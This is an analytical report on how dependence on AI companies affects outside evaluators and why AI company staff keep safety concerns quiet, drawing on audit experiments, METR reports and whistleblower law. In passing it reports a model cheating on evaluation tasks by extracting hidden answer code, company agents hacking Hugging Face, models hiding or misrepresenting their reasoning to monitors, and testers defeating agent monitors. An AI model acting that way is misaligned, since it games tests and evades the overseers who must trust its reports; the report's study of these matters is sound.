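A government institute doesn't need the company's money either. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent for security flaws. OpenAI calls this work a collaboration. Such an institute may have other reasons to keep quiet, such as national security or a wish to see the country's AI industry succeed.

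### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of what happens when evaluators stop depending on the firms they evaluate. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their yearly environmental audits.

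Under the usual arrangement, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors presumably took no measurements.

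The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for two years, and the other 240 kept the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
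- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the remeasured ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at plants in the usual system, whose auditors weren't expecting the check. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they showed compliance without attracting attention.

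| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the reform didn't work only by attracting more honest people.

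About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

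Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

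The four parts of the reform were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. They probably depended on each other. Without checks on their readings, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and checks would have been a weak incentive if plants could still have hired the most lenient firm. Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped, but no group of plants had only the other three parts that year for comparison. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that, for example, a central fund would work on its own.

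### Factory auditors, raters and red-teamers

Auditors who inspect working conditions at factories show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had audited the factory before.

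Payers were not randomly assigned to these audits, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Customers may be more willing to pay for an audit when they already suspect trouble, and the auditors they pay would then find more violations even if all auditors were equally honest. A factory may also have fixed some of its problems by the time an auditor returns.

These studies apply less well to rating than to some other AI work. A polluting plant wants a clean report whether or not it is true, but an AI company usually wants accurate labels from its raters, because wrong labels make its model worse. If a rater hides her opinion, the likely cause is a badly designed check, such as paying raters to match each other, that penalises answers the company would have wanted.

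A company that hires a red-teamer wants to learn about a dangerous fault before attackers do, but it may not want the public or a regulator to learn about it. The red-teamer could therefore be candid in her private report while the company publishes a reassuring summary. Paying her from a central fund wouldn't change what the company publishes.

An outside evaluator who publishes a verdict on a model is closest to the Gujarat auditor, with two large differences. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, so each has some bargaining power, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms competing for work in the first year. But Gujarat plants had to submit an audit, while an AI company that invites an evaluator voluntarily can respond to a harsh report by inviting nobody next time.

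### What outside evaluators agree to

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors sign an NDA, as red-teamers do, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and "factual accuracy". Reviewing for accuracy gives the company more room to object, because it may agree with an assessor on every test result and still dispute whether it is accurate to call the model deceptive.

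One of the excerpts allows an assessor to publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including outputs from earlier versions of a model that the company later releases. So an assessor who finds a serious fault in an early version may need permission to describe it, even after OpenAI has released a corrected version. Another excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential. A third ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

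METR (2026) reports working under such terms when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions or wording about risk because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

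OpenAI seems to have used this power sparingly in an earlier case. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist that OpenAI had filled in, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of these removals affected METR's conclusions or tone. It is harder to know what would happen to a report that recommended against a release, because the company would then have a strong reason to break an informal understanding.

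The terms vary a lot from one project to the next, even for the same evaluator.

| METR's project | Access and time | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers and calls with staff, over about ten weeks | Could review it before publication, but changed nothing |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information, for a one-month assessment period | Could withdraw or redact its own information, but couldn't veto the report |
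| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and its raw reasoning | Had to approve the report |
| Investigation of a hacking incident, summer 2026 | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Could redact information |

The incident in the last row involved OpenAI's agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated it. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They couldn't question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. Although donors fund METR, the investigators also relied on OpenAI's resources, using about $400,000 worth of its other models,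 at OpenAI's expense, to read the records.

Secrecy also limits how well evaluators can check each other's work. METR (2026) says that under its confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company's secrets, but it may also keep drafts from colleagues who might have spotted a mistake.

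### Whether dependence softens the reports

METR itself provides the clearest evidence that access affects its reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make these operations very hard to stop.

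The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Suppose an evaluator offers the same terms to ten companies, three of which have a serious problem. If two of those three withdraw, readers see a problem at one company in eight instead of three in ten, even though every sentence in the report is true.

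METR wrote that its need for good relations with companies affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Most careful researchers would drop a weak, irrelevant claim, but it is a problem if an evaluator keeps similar claims that flatter a company.

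On the other hand, METR has published blunt criticism of a company that gave it access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the evidence Anthropic presented didn't adequately support this conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Its agreement probably made the criticism easier for Anthropic to accept, so the episode doesn't show how either side would behave if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release.

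Evaluators also make many choices that no company needs to approve. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the figure its client preferred, although it isn't obvious which one that would be, since a high figure makes a model look both more capable and more dangerous.

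### Safe harbour, pooled funding and assigned auditors

A legal safe harbour is a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies offer one and stop suspending the accounts of researchers who do this work. Suspension may be the more common worry. A researcher who asks a chatbot 500 questions about poisons looks much like someone who plans to use them, and losing her account could end her study.

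Companies can reasonably object that a poisoner could claim to be a researcher. To address this, they could ask researchers to register their projects beforehand with a university or another trusted body, and to report dangerous findings privately before publishing them. Companies wouldn't choose the researchers, pay them or approve what they publish. But they would still control access to unreleased models and internal records, so a safe harbour mainly helps people who test released products.

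Reward programmes give outsiders permission for a narrower set of tests. OpenAI, for example, invites reports of hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, even though someone who tried it on 20 users would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold is sensible for a reward programme because it spares OpenAI from chasing flukes, but a law or company policy that protects researchers shouldn't copy it.

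With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and someone else decides which evaluators receive the money. METR needs this less than most evaluators, because donors already support it. A fund would do more for small specialist firms, such as those that test for biological risks, if they now rely on fees from a few AI companies. It wouldn't help an evaluator that fears losing access. The Gujarat experiment is also an imperfect precedent, because the researchers raised the money for its central fund themselves, so it didn't test whether companies that pay into a fund would try to influence the people who run it.

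Assigning auditors would change more, because a regulator or another outside body would pick the evaluator and the company couldn't dismiss it. The advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* urges the US Congress to require something close to this. Independent organisations would regularly assess AI companies, with access to internal models, and would not need the companies' approval for the final report. The article presents METR's pilot as an example to follow.

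The main obstacle to random assignment is the shortage of evaluators. It has little effect if only two or three organisations can do the work, and it could send a cybersecurity specialist to assess a biological risk. It is also hard to decide how long an assignment should last. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client, but Short, Toffel and Hugill found that returning auditors reported fewer violations. One compromise would be a fixed term of several years that the company could neither shorten nor renew.

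A second team could then recheck a sample of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If an evaluator misreports five of 50 test results and the second team reruns ten of the 50 at random, the team has about a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one misreported result. Rechecks are much less useful for judgments. A second team could reproduce all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and still be unable to prove whether 11 hours or 71 hours was the fairer summary. It could at least require the evaluator to choose its method before seeing the results, or to publish every version, as METR did.

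### Whether independence costs access and expertise

Many of the people who know most about a model work for its developer, and an evaluator that has little contact with the company may not know what to ask them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the way its models write out their reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the published report would probably never have discovered the mistake.

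Embedded testers have had similar success. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A later three-week test at OpenAI, with a Redwood Research employee, found more.

Some experiments are also too demanding for most outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations had the equipment and skills to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead. It changed its procedure in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

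These are good reasons to let evaluators in, but they don't justify letting companies choose, dismiss or overrule them. Auditors in the reformed Gujarat system went inside the plants just as other auditors did, and they were independent because the plants couldn't replace them. AI evaluators have to give up independence to get access largely because companies can refuse to let them in.

A contract could reduce that problem even without a new law. The company could promise access for two years, whatever the evaluator publishes, and limit its review to removing specific secrets. An outside arbitrator could settle disagreements about what counts as a secret. METR supports trying different kinds of assessment before anyone adds the "friction" of formal oversight. That is sensible while evaluators are still working out which tests are useful, though companies could get used to having a veto.

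Access that a company grants voluntarily also has limits. To check Anthropic's answers in 2025, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person. That person's account wasn't substantially different, but METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models. An assigned auditor with a legal right to see the records could have checked those estimates without volunteers.

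## Why workers and safety staff keep concerns to themselves

An auditor with full access to a company's records will still miss any concern that an employee never wrote down. Employees keep quiet for several reasons, and a company that guesses the wrong one will probably choose a remedy that doesn't work.

### Four reasons for silence before a launch

Suppose a safety reviewer is testing a model that her company plans to launch on Thursday. The model helped her get around a safeguard in 4 of her 50 attempts, and she thinks the company should delay the launch by two weeks. On Monday her manager asks whether anyone has concerns, and she says nothing.

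An employee may keep a concern to herself because she fears punishment. Her manager could call her difficult or leave her off the next project, and she could lose equity if the company fired her. In the rule for truthful reporting, this fear equals the chance that she is identified multiplied by what she would then lose.

Or she may think speaking up is useless. The advertisements are already running, and the last two reviewers who asked for a delay didn't get one. Even if nobody punished her, she would spend an evening writing a memo that changed nothing.

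Loyalty can keep an employee quiet even if she expects her manager to listen. Her friends may have worked on the product for a year, and she may believe that delaying it would help a less careful competitor.

She may also stay quiet to keep her influence. If she thinks colleagues will discount her opinion once she has objected to a launch, she may prefer to save her objection for a more dangerous model. Suppose she thinks objecting now has a 20 per cent chance of preventing this model's harm, but would cut her chance of stopping next year's model, which would do twice as much harm, from 40 to 25 per cent. If this model's harm counts as 1, objecting prevents an expected 0.20 of harm now but adds an expected 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 later, so she waits. Waiting is sensible if her estimates are right, but if she reaches the same result every year, she will never object.

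| Reason for silence | What might get her to speak | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Anonymity, or protection against dismissal | A promise to read every report carefully |
| Belief that speaking is useless | A rule that management must answer each objection in writing before a launch | Anonymity |
| Loyalty | Asking every reviewer for the best case against the launch, so that making it isn't disloyal | Protection against dismissal |
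| Wish to keep influence | Requiring reviewers to report every failed test, so that a report costs no goodwill | A cash reward |

Many people will have more than one of these reasons and may not know which matters most. A reviewer who stays quiet out of fear can easily tell herself she is saving her influence for later.

### Research on employee silence

Most research on why employees stay silent comes from ordinary workplaces. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. They recruited the employees from part-time MBA classes and promised them confidentiality. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up.

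They most often kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 per cent). Another 35 per cent had not raised problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. One man at a non-profit said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process". A safety reviewer might notice similar problems in a company's tests.

Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern found that employees most often kept silent because they feared being seen negatively and damaging relationships as a result. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third. Legal protection against dismissal wouldn't do much about the fear of being seen negatively, since no law can stop colleagues from thinking of someone as a complainer.

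Milliken and colleagues recorded every reason their interviewees gave for staying silent, so the same person could count under both fear and futility. A woman at a consulting firm hadn't reported an incompetent senior colleague because she didn't want to look like she was complaining and didn't want to hurt his feelings. A man in information systems had raised a concern and heard that he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing his job, so he became a "yes man". He first stayed silent out of fear, but by the time of the interview he sounded more resigned. The researchers found reasons the hardest thing to classify. Their coding matched 82.5 per cent of the time on why people had stayed silent, compared with 99.7 per cent on whether they had been in such a situation.

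In 1999, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. She surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company, asking, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams that felt safer did more of the things that help a team learn, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors. But the survey mainly measured whether people felt safe in their team, so a team of safety reviewers could score well and still believe that senior management ignores what they write.

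Complaint counts can be misleading. In Edmondson's earlier research on hospital units, the better-led units reported more medication errors, apparently because their staff felt able to mention them. An AI company whose reviewers raise 40 concerns before a launch may therefore be safer than one whose reviewers raise three.

Some people stay silent without feeling afraid at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to test whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and then developed survey scales for five of them. The scales helped to predict who stayed silent, even after taking other known causes into account. A reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs:

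- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before she speaks.
- She shouldn't go over her boss's head.
- She shouldn't embarrass her boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt her career.

A reviewer who believes she needs solid data before raising a concern could easily stay silent when a model is due to launch on Thursday. If she got around its safeguard in 4 of 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. If she waits for a more precise estimate, the company will have launched the model by the time she speaks up. Her manager could help by asking for early findings and how uncertain they are.

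Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports that Detert and Edmondson found that people sometimes feel that speaking up is "wrong or out of place" rather than intensely frightening. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives* notes that other researchers have proposed that such beliefs begin in early socialisation. If so, a new hotline won't change them quickly. None of the five beliefs is simply that nothing will change, so the scales that measure them provide little evidence about futility as a reason for silence.

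Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. They ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. The link was weaker when supervisors seemed open to hearing from employees. A powerless person has more to lose from an angry boss and less chance of changing the boss's mind, so the finding doesn't show whether fear or futility matters more.

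Michael Knoll and Rolf van Dick published a questionnaire in 2013 with separate scales for silence out of fear, out of resignation, to protect others and for selfish advantage, though none quite matches the wish to keep influence. An AI company could also learn about motives by changing one thing at a time. If reviewers raise more concerns when they get an anonymous form, fear was probably holding some of them back. If they leave the form empty until management publishes what it did about earlier concerns, they probably kept quiet mainly because they thought speaking up would change nothing.

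### GlobalLogic's raters

Raters have little influence over a launch that they could lose by speaking up, so they more likely stay silent because they are afraid or think speaking up won't change anything. People who evaluated Google's AI products for the vendor GlobalLogic described both reasons.

Ricardo Levario was a task lead on a team of GlobalLogic "super-raters", who earned more than the company's general raters. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic fired him in February 2025, during a conflict over a union campaign. A complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, alleged that the company fired him for raising pay issues. It also alleged that his dismissal "resulted in a chill" on his co-workers' willingness to exercise their rights, according to Fortune (2025). Levario said that people who pushed for better conditions were "intimidated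 or fired".

The complaint gives only the workers' side. The Nation wrote in May 2025 that Levario and others who had filed complaints had little legal recourse, because the Trump administration had incapacitated the agency. There appears to be no public ruling on whether GlobalLogic broke the law.

Two months after the dismissal, GlobalLogic workers published a letter demanding fairer pay, so any chilling effect didn't silence everyone. A joint letter is safer than a solitary complaint, since a vendor can't easily replace everyone who supports it. But both the dispute and the letter were about working conditions. A rater who watched Levario lose his job might decide never to criticise anything, including the chatbot, or she might conclude that she can safely point out the chatbot's mistakes as long as she doesn't complain about pay.

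For its 2025 investigation, reprinted on casilli.fr, the Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic raters. Some asked for anonymity, one for fear of professional reprisal. GlobalLogic had been laying off raters since the start of the year. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said a supervisor questioned her productivity and told her to "just get the numbers done" without worrying about what she was "putting out there". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she didn't know. A rater told this by her supervisor learns that raising a concern about quality is unwelcome and probably useless.

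Another rater said that when two people rated the same answer differently, they had to hold a "consensus meeting", and in her experience the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the rating. The vendor would then have two matching ratings, one of which might not reflect what the rater believed. This is only one worker's account, and some people who change their minds in such meetings have heard a good argument. A vendor could check whether raters were persuaded or pressured by keeping both original ratings and asking each rater privately after the meeting which one she prefers.

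A third rater said that he and his colleagues weren't very surprised when Google's search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza, because they had seen plenty of strange answers from the models. They may have given those answers low ratings, so his remark doesn't show that they had kept quiet.

GlobalLogic declined to comment on the investigation. Google said that its suppliers employ the raters, who are temporarily assigned to give outside feedback on its products. It didn't address the consensus meetings in that statement.

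### What AI company staff say anonymously

The clearest evidence that people stay quiet to keep their influence comes from a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published some of the employees' concerns without naming them or saying which company each worked for. One employee thought their lab couldn't contain a human-level AI that tried to escape, even though the lab expected to build one soon.

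Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of the people who shared concerns had been weighing whether to go public, but expected to lose their say in important decisions if they did. Talking privately to a government contractor let them warn someone outside their companies while keeping that influence. Harris gave no count, and readers have only his summary of what these people thought. The four companies didn't immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

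A more recent survey, by Movchan Agency, is harder to interpret. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

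The 82 per cent figure counts only people who stayed quiet because speaking felt risky, so it excludes anyone who thought speaking was safe but useless. It is very close to the 85 per cent that Milliken and colleagues found among consultants, bankers and other employees more than 20 years earlier. The questions were different, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that AI companies are unusually bad at hearing concerns, though the concerns their staff withhold may involve greater dangers.

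The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns to protect AI employees, is surveying staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI about what stops people from speaking up. All the questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI advises people to answer on their own device and network.

AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It recruits people through routes that give some indication of where they work, and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. These checks would stop most pranksters, but a former employee or someone with a friend at the company could probably pass them.

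AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" for its survey, but says in its FAQ that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Perhaps it records movements within the form but not IP addresses, which would be a reasonable compromise. An employee with a lot of equity would still want to know which statement is accurate before she answers. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

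Journalists can check a source's job directly, though readers have to trust the journalist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees want to stop training new models. Several said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

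OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 are very worried. If 10 per cent of the very worried staff and 1 per cent of the others talk to a reporter, the reporter will have 28 sources, 20 of them very worried. That is more than 70 per cent of the sources, compared with 20 per cent of the staff.

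Anonymous sources are more useful for claims that someone can check. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported part of that claim when he said publicly that the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning is fragile and getting worse. The complaint that executives are out of touch is much harder to check, and it is also the one an employee would be least likely to make under her own name.

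### What people say under their own names

Readers can judge a named witness's expertise and motives, but fear keeps some people from speaking under their own names. Many speak only after they have left. A researcher named Marks resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the most worried people also have the most influence and equity to lose, so named testimony from current staff would understate the concern. But people who resign in protest are probably more worried than most of those who stay, so their testimony could overstate it.

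Current staff do sometimes speak publicly in large numbers. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their chief executives have since voiced similar worries, so an employee who says that AI is moving too fast risks fairly little. A reviewer who wants to postpone a launch risks more, because she is asking particular colleagues to give something up.

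The most detailed account of a company that welcomed dissent comes from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired around the start of October. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. This is more believable because they have little reason to flatter the employer that fired them. But part of their defence is that they followed the norms of the time, so it helps them if those norms were open. They also worked on safety, where raising concerns is part of the job, so a product engineer might have had a different experience.

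Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

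OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations of its rules on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader agreed with the three employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

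Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details, such as the privacy of the people involved or the risk of a lawsuit. But its remaining staff have to decide how to behave without those details. Like the moderators who had no copy of their NDAs, they may avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including legitimate conversations with METR. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would make staff less afraid of such conversations, even if every allegation against the three were true.

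An earlier dismissal had raised similar doubts. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. They are campaigning for a new law, but their point holds even if OpenAI's explanation is accurate, because colleagues can't verify that either.

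Public cases offer some evidence that speaking up isn't useless. AIWI reviewed six publicly identified whistleblowers from AI companies. All six raised their concerns internally before going outside, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. Cases that changed nothing are less likely to become well known, so an employee shouldn't expect the same success rate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a larger set of cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Everyone in that set eventually spoke up, so it can't show why other people with the same knowledge didn't.

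## Reporting channels and legal protection

The legal protection for someone who speaks up depends heavily on whom she tells. For example, the safety reviewer who got around a safeguard in 4 of 50 attempts could raise an internal concern by telling her manager or using a company hotline. Telling a public authority, such as California's attorney general, would be a report to a regulator. Telling a journalist or posting her results online would be a public disclosure. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), uses the same three categories.

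A manager can fix the fault fastest but may also want to launch the product on schedule. A regulator can keep the company's secrets but may take months to act. Reporting the fault to a newspaper makes the information public, including to competitors and attackers.

An outside evaluator such as METR is harder to classify as a reporting channel. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) counts a disclosure as public if it is made to anyone other than the company or the relevant government bodies. By that definition, an employee who disclosed information to METR without permission would have made a public disclosure, even if METR never repeated it.

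### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. This works well in industries with detailed safety rules, such as aviation, where a mechanic can name the inspection an airline skipped. An AI safety reviewer often has no such rule to cite, because launching a model too early is not in itself illegal.

Wilson and colleagues found that the United States had federal whistleblower laws for aviation, nuclear power, food safety and mining, but none for AI. In 44 states, employers may not fire people for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required the worker to identify a specific law that the employer broke. New York goes further and protects reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety.

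The OpenAI whistleblowers who went to the SEC in 2024 partly got around this problem by treating broken safety promises as a fraud on investors. That argument fails if a company never promised anything, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so employees of the most careless company could have the least protection.

Lawmakers have a reason to prefer the narrower rule, which protects only reports of lawbreaking. A court can decide whether a company broke a law, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether 4 failures in 50 make a model dangerous. A law that also covers dangers that break no law has to say how serious the danger must be and how sure the employee must be.

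### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on whether employees' reports matter comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Healthcare workers may also have better chances to spot fraud. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure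 or losing responsibilities as a result of speaking up.

The study covers only exposed frauds, so it can't show how many employees knew of one and said nothing. It is also an imperfect model for AI because fraud is illegal and leaves money to recover, whereas a reviewer who prevents an accident produces no settlement to share.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal hotline reports that employees of American public companies had made through systems run by NAVEX Global. In a 2018 summary of the research, they reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less in settlements over three years. That increase is roughly the difference between a company with average hotline use and one with higher use than five-sixths of companies.

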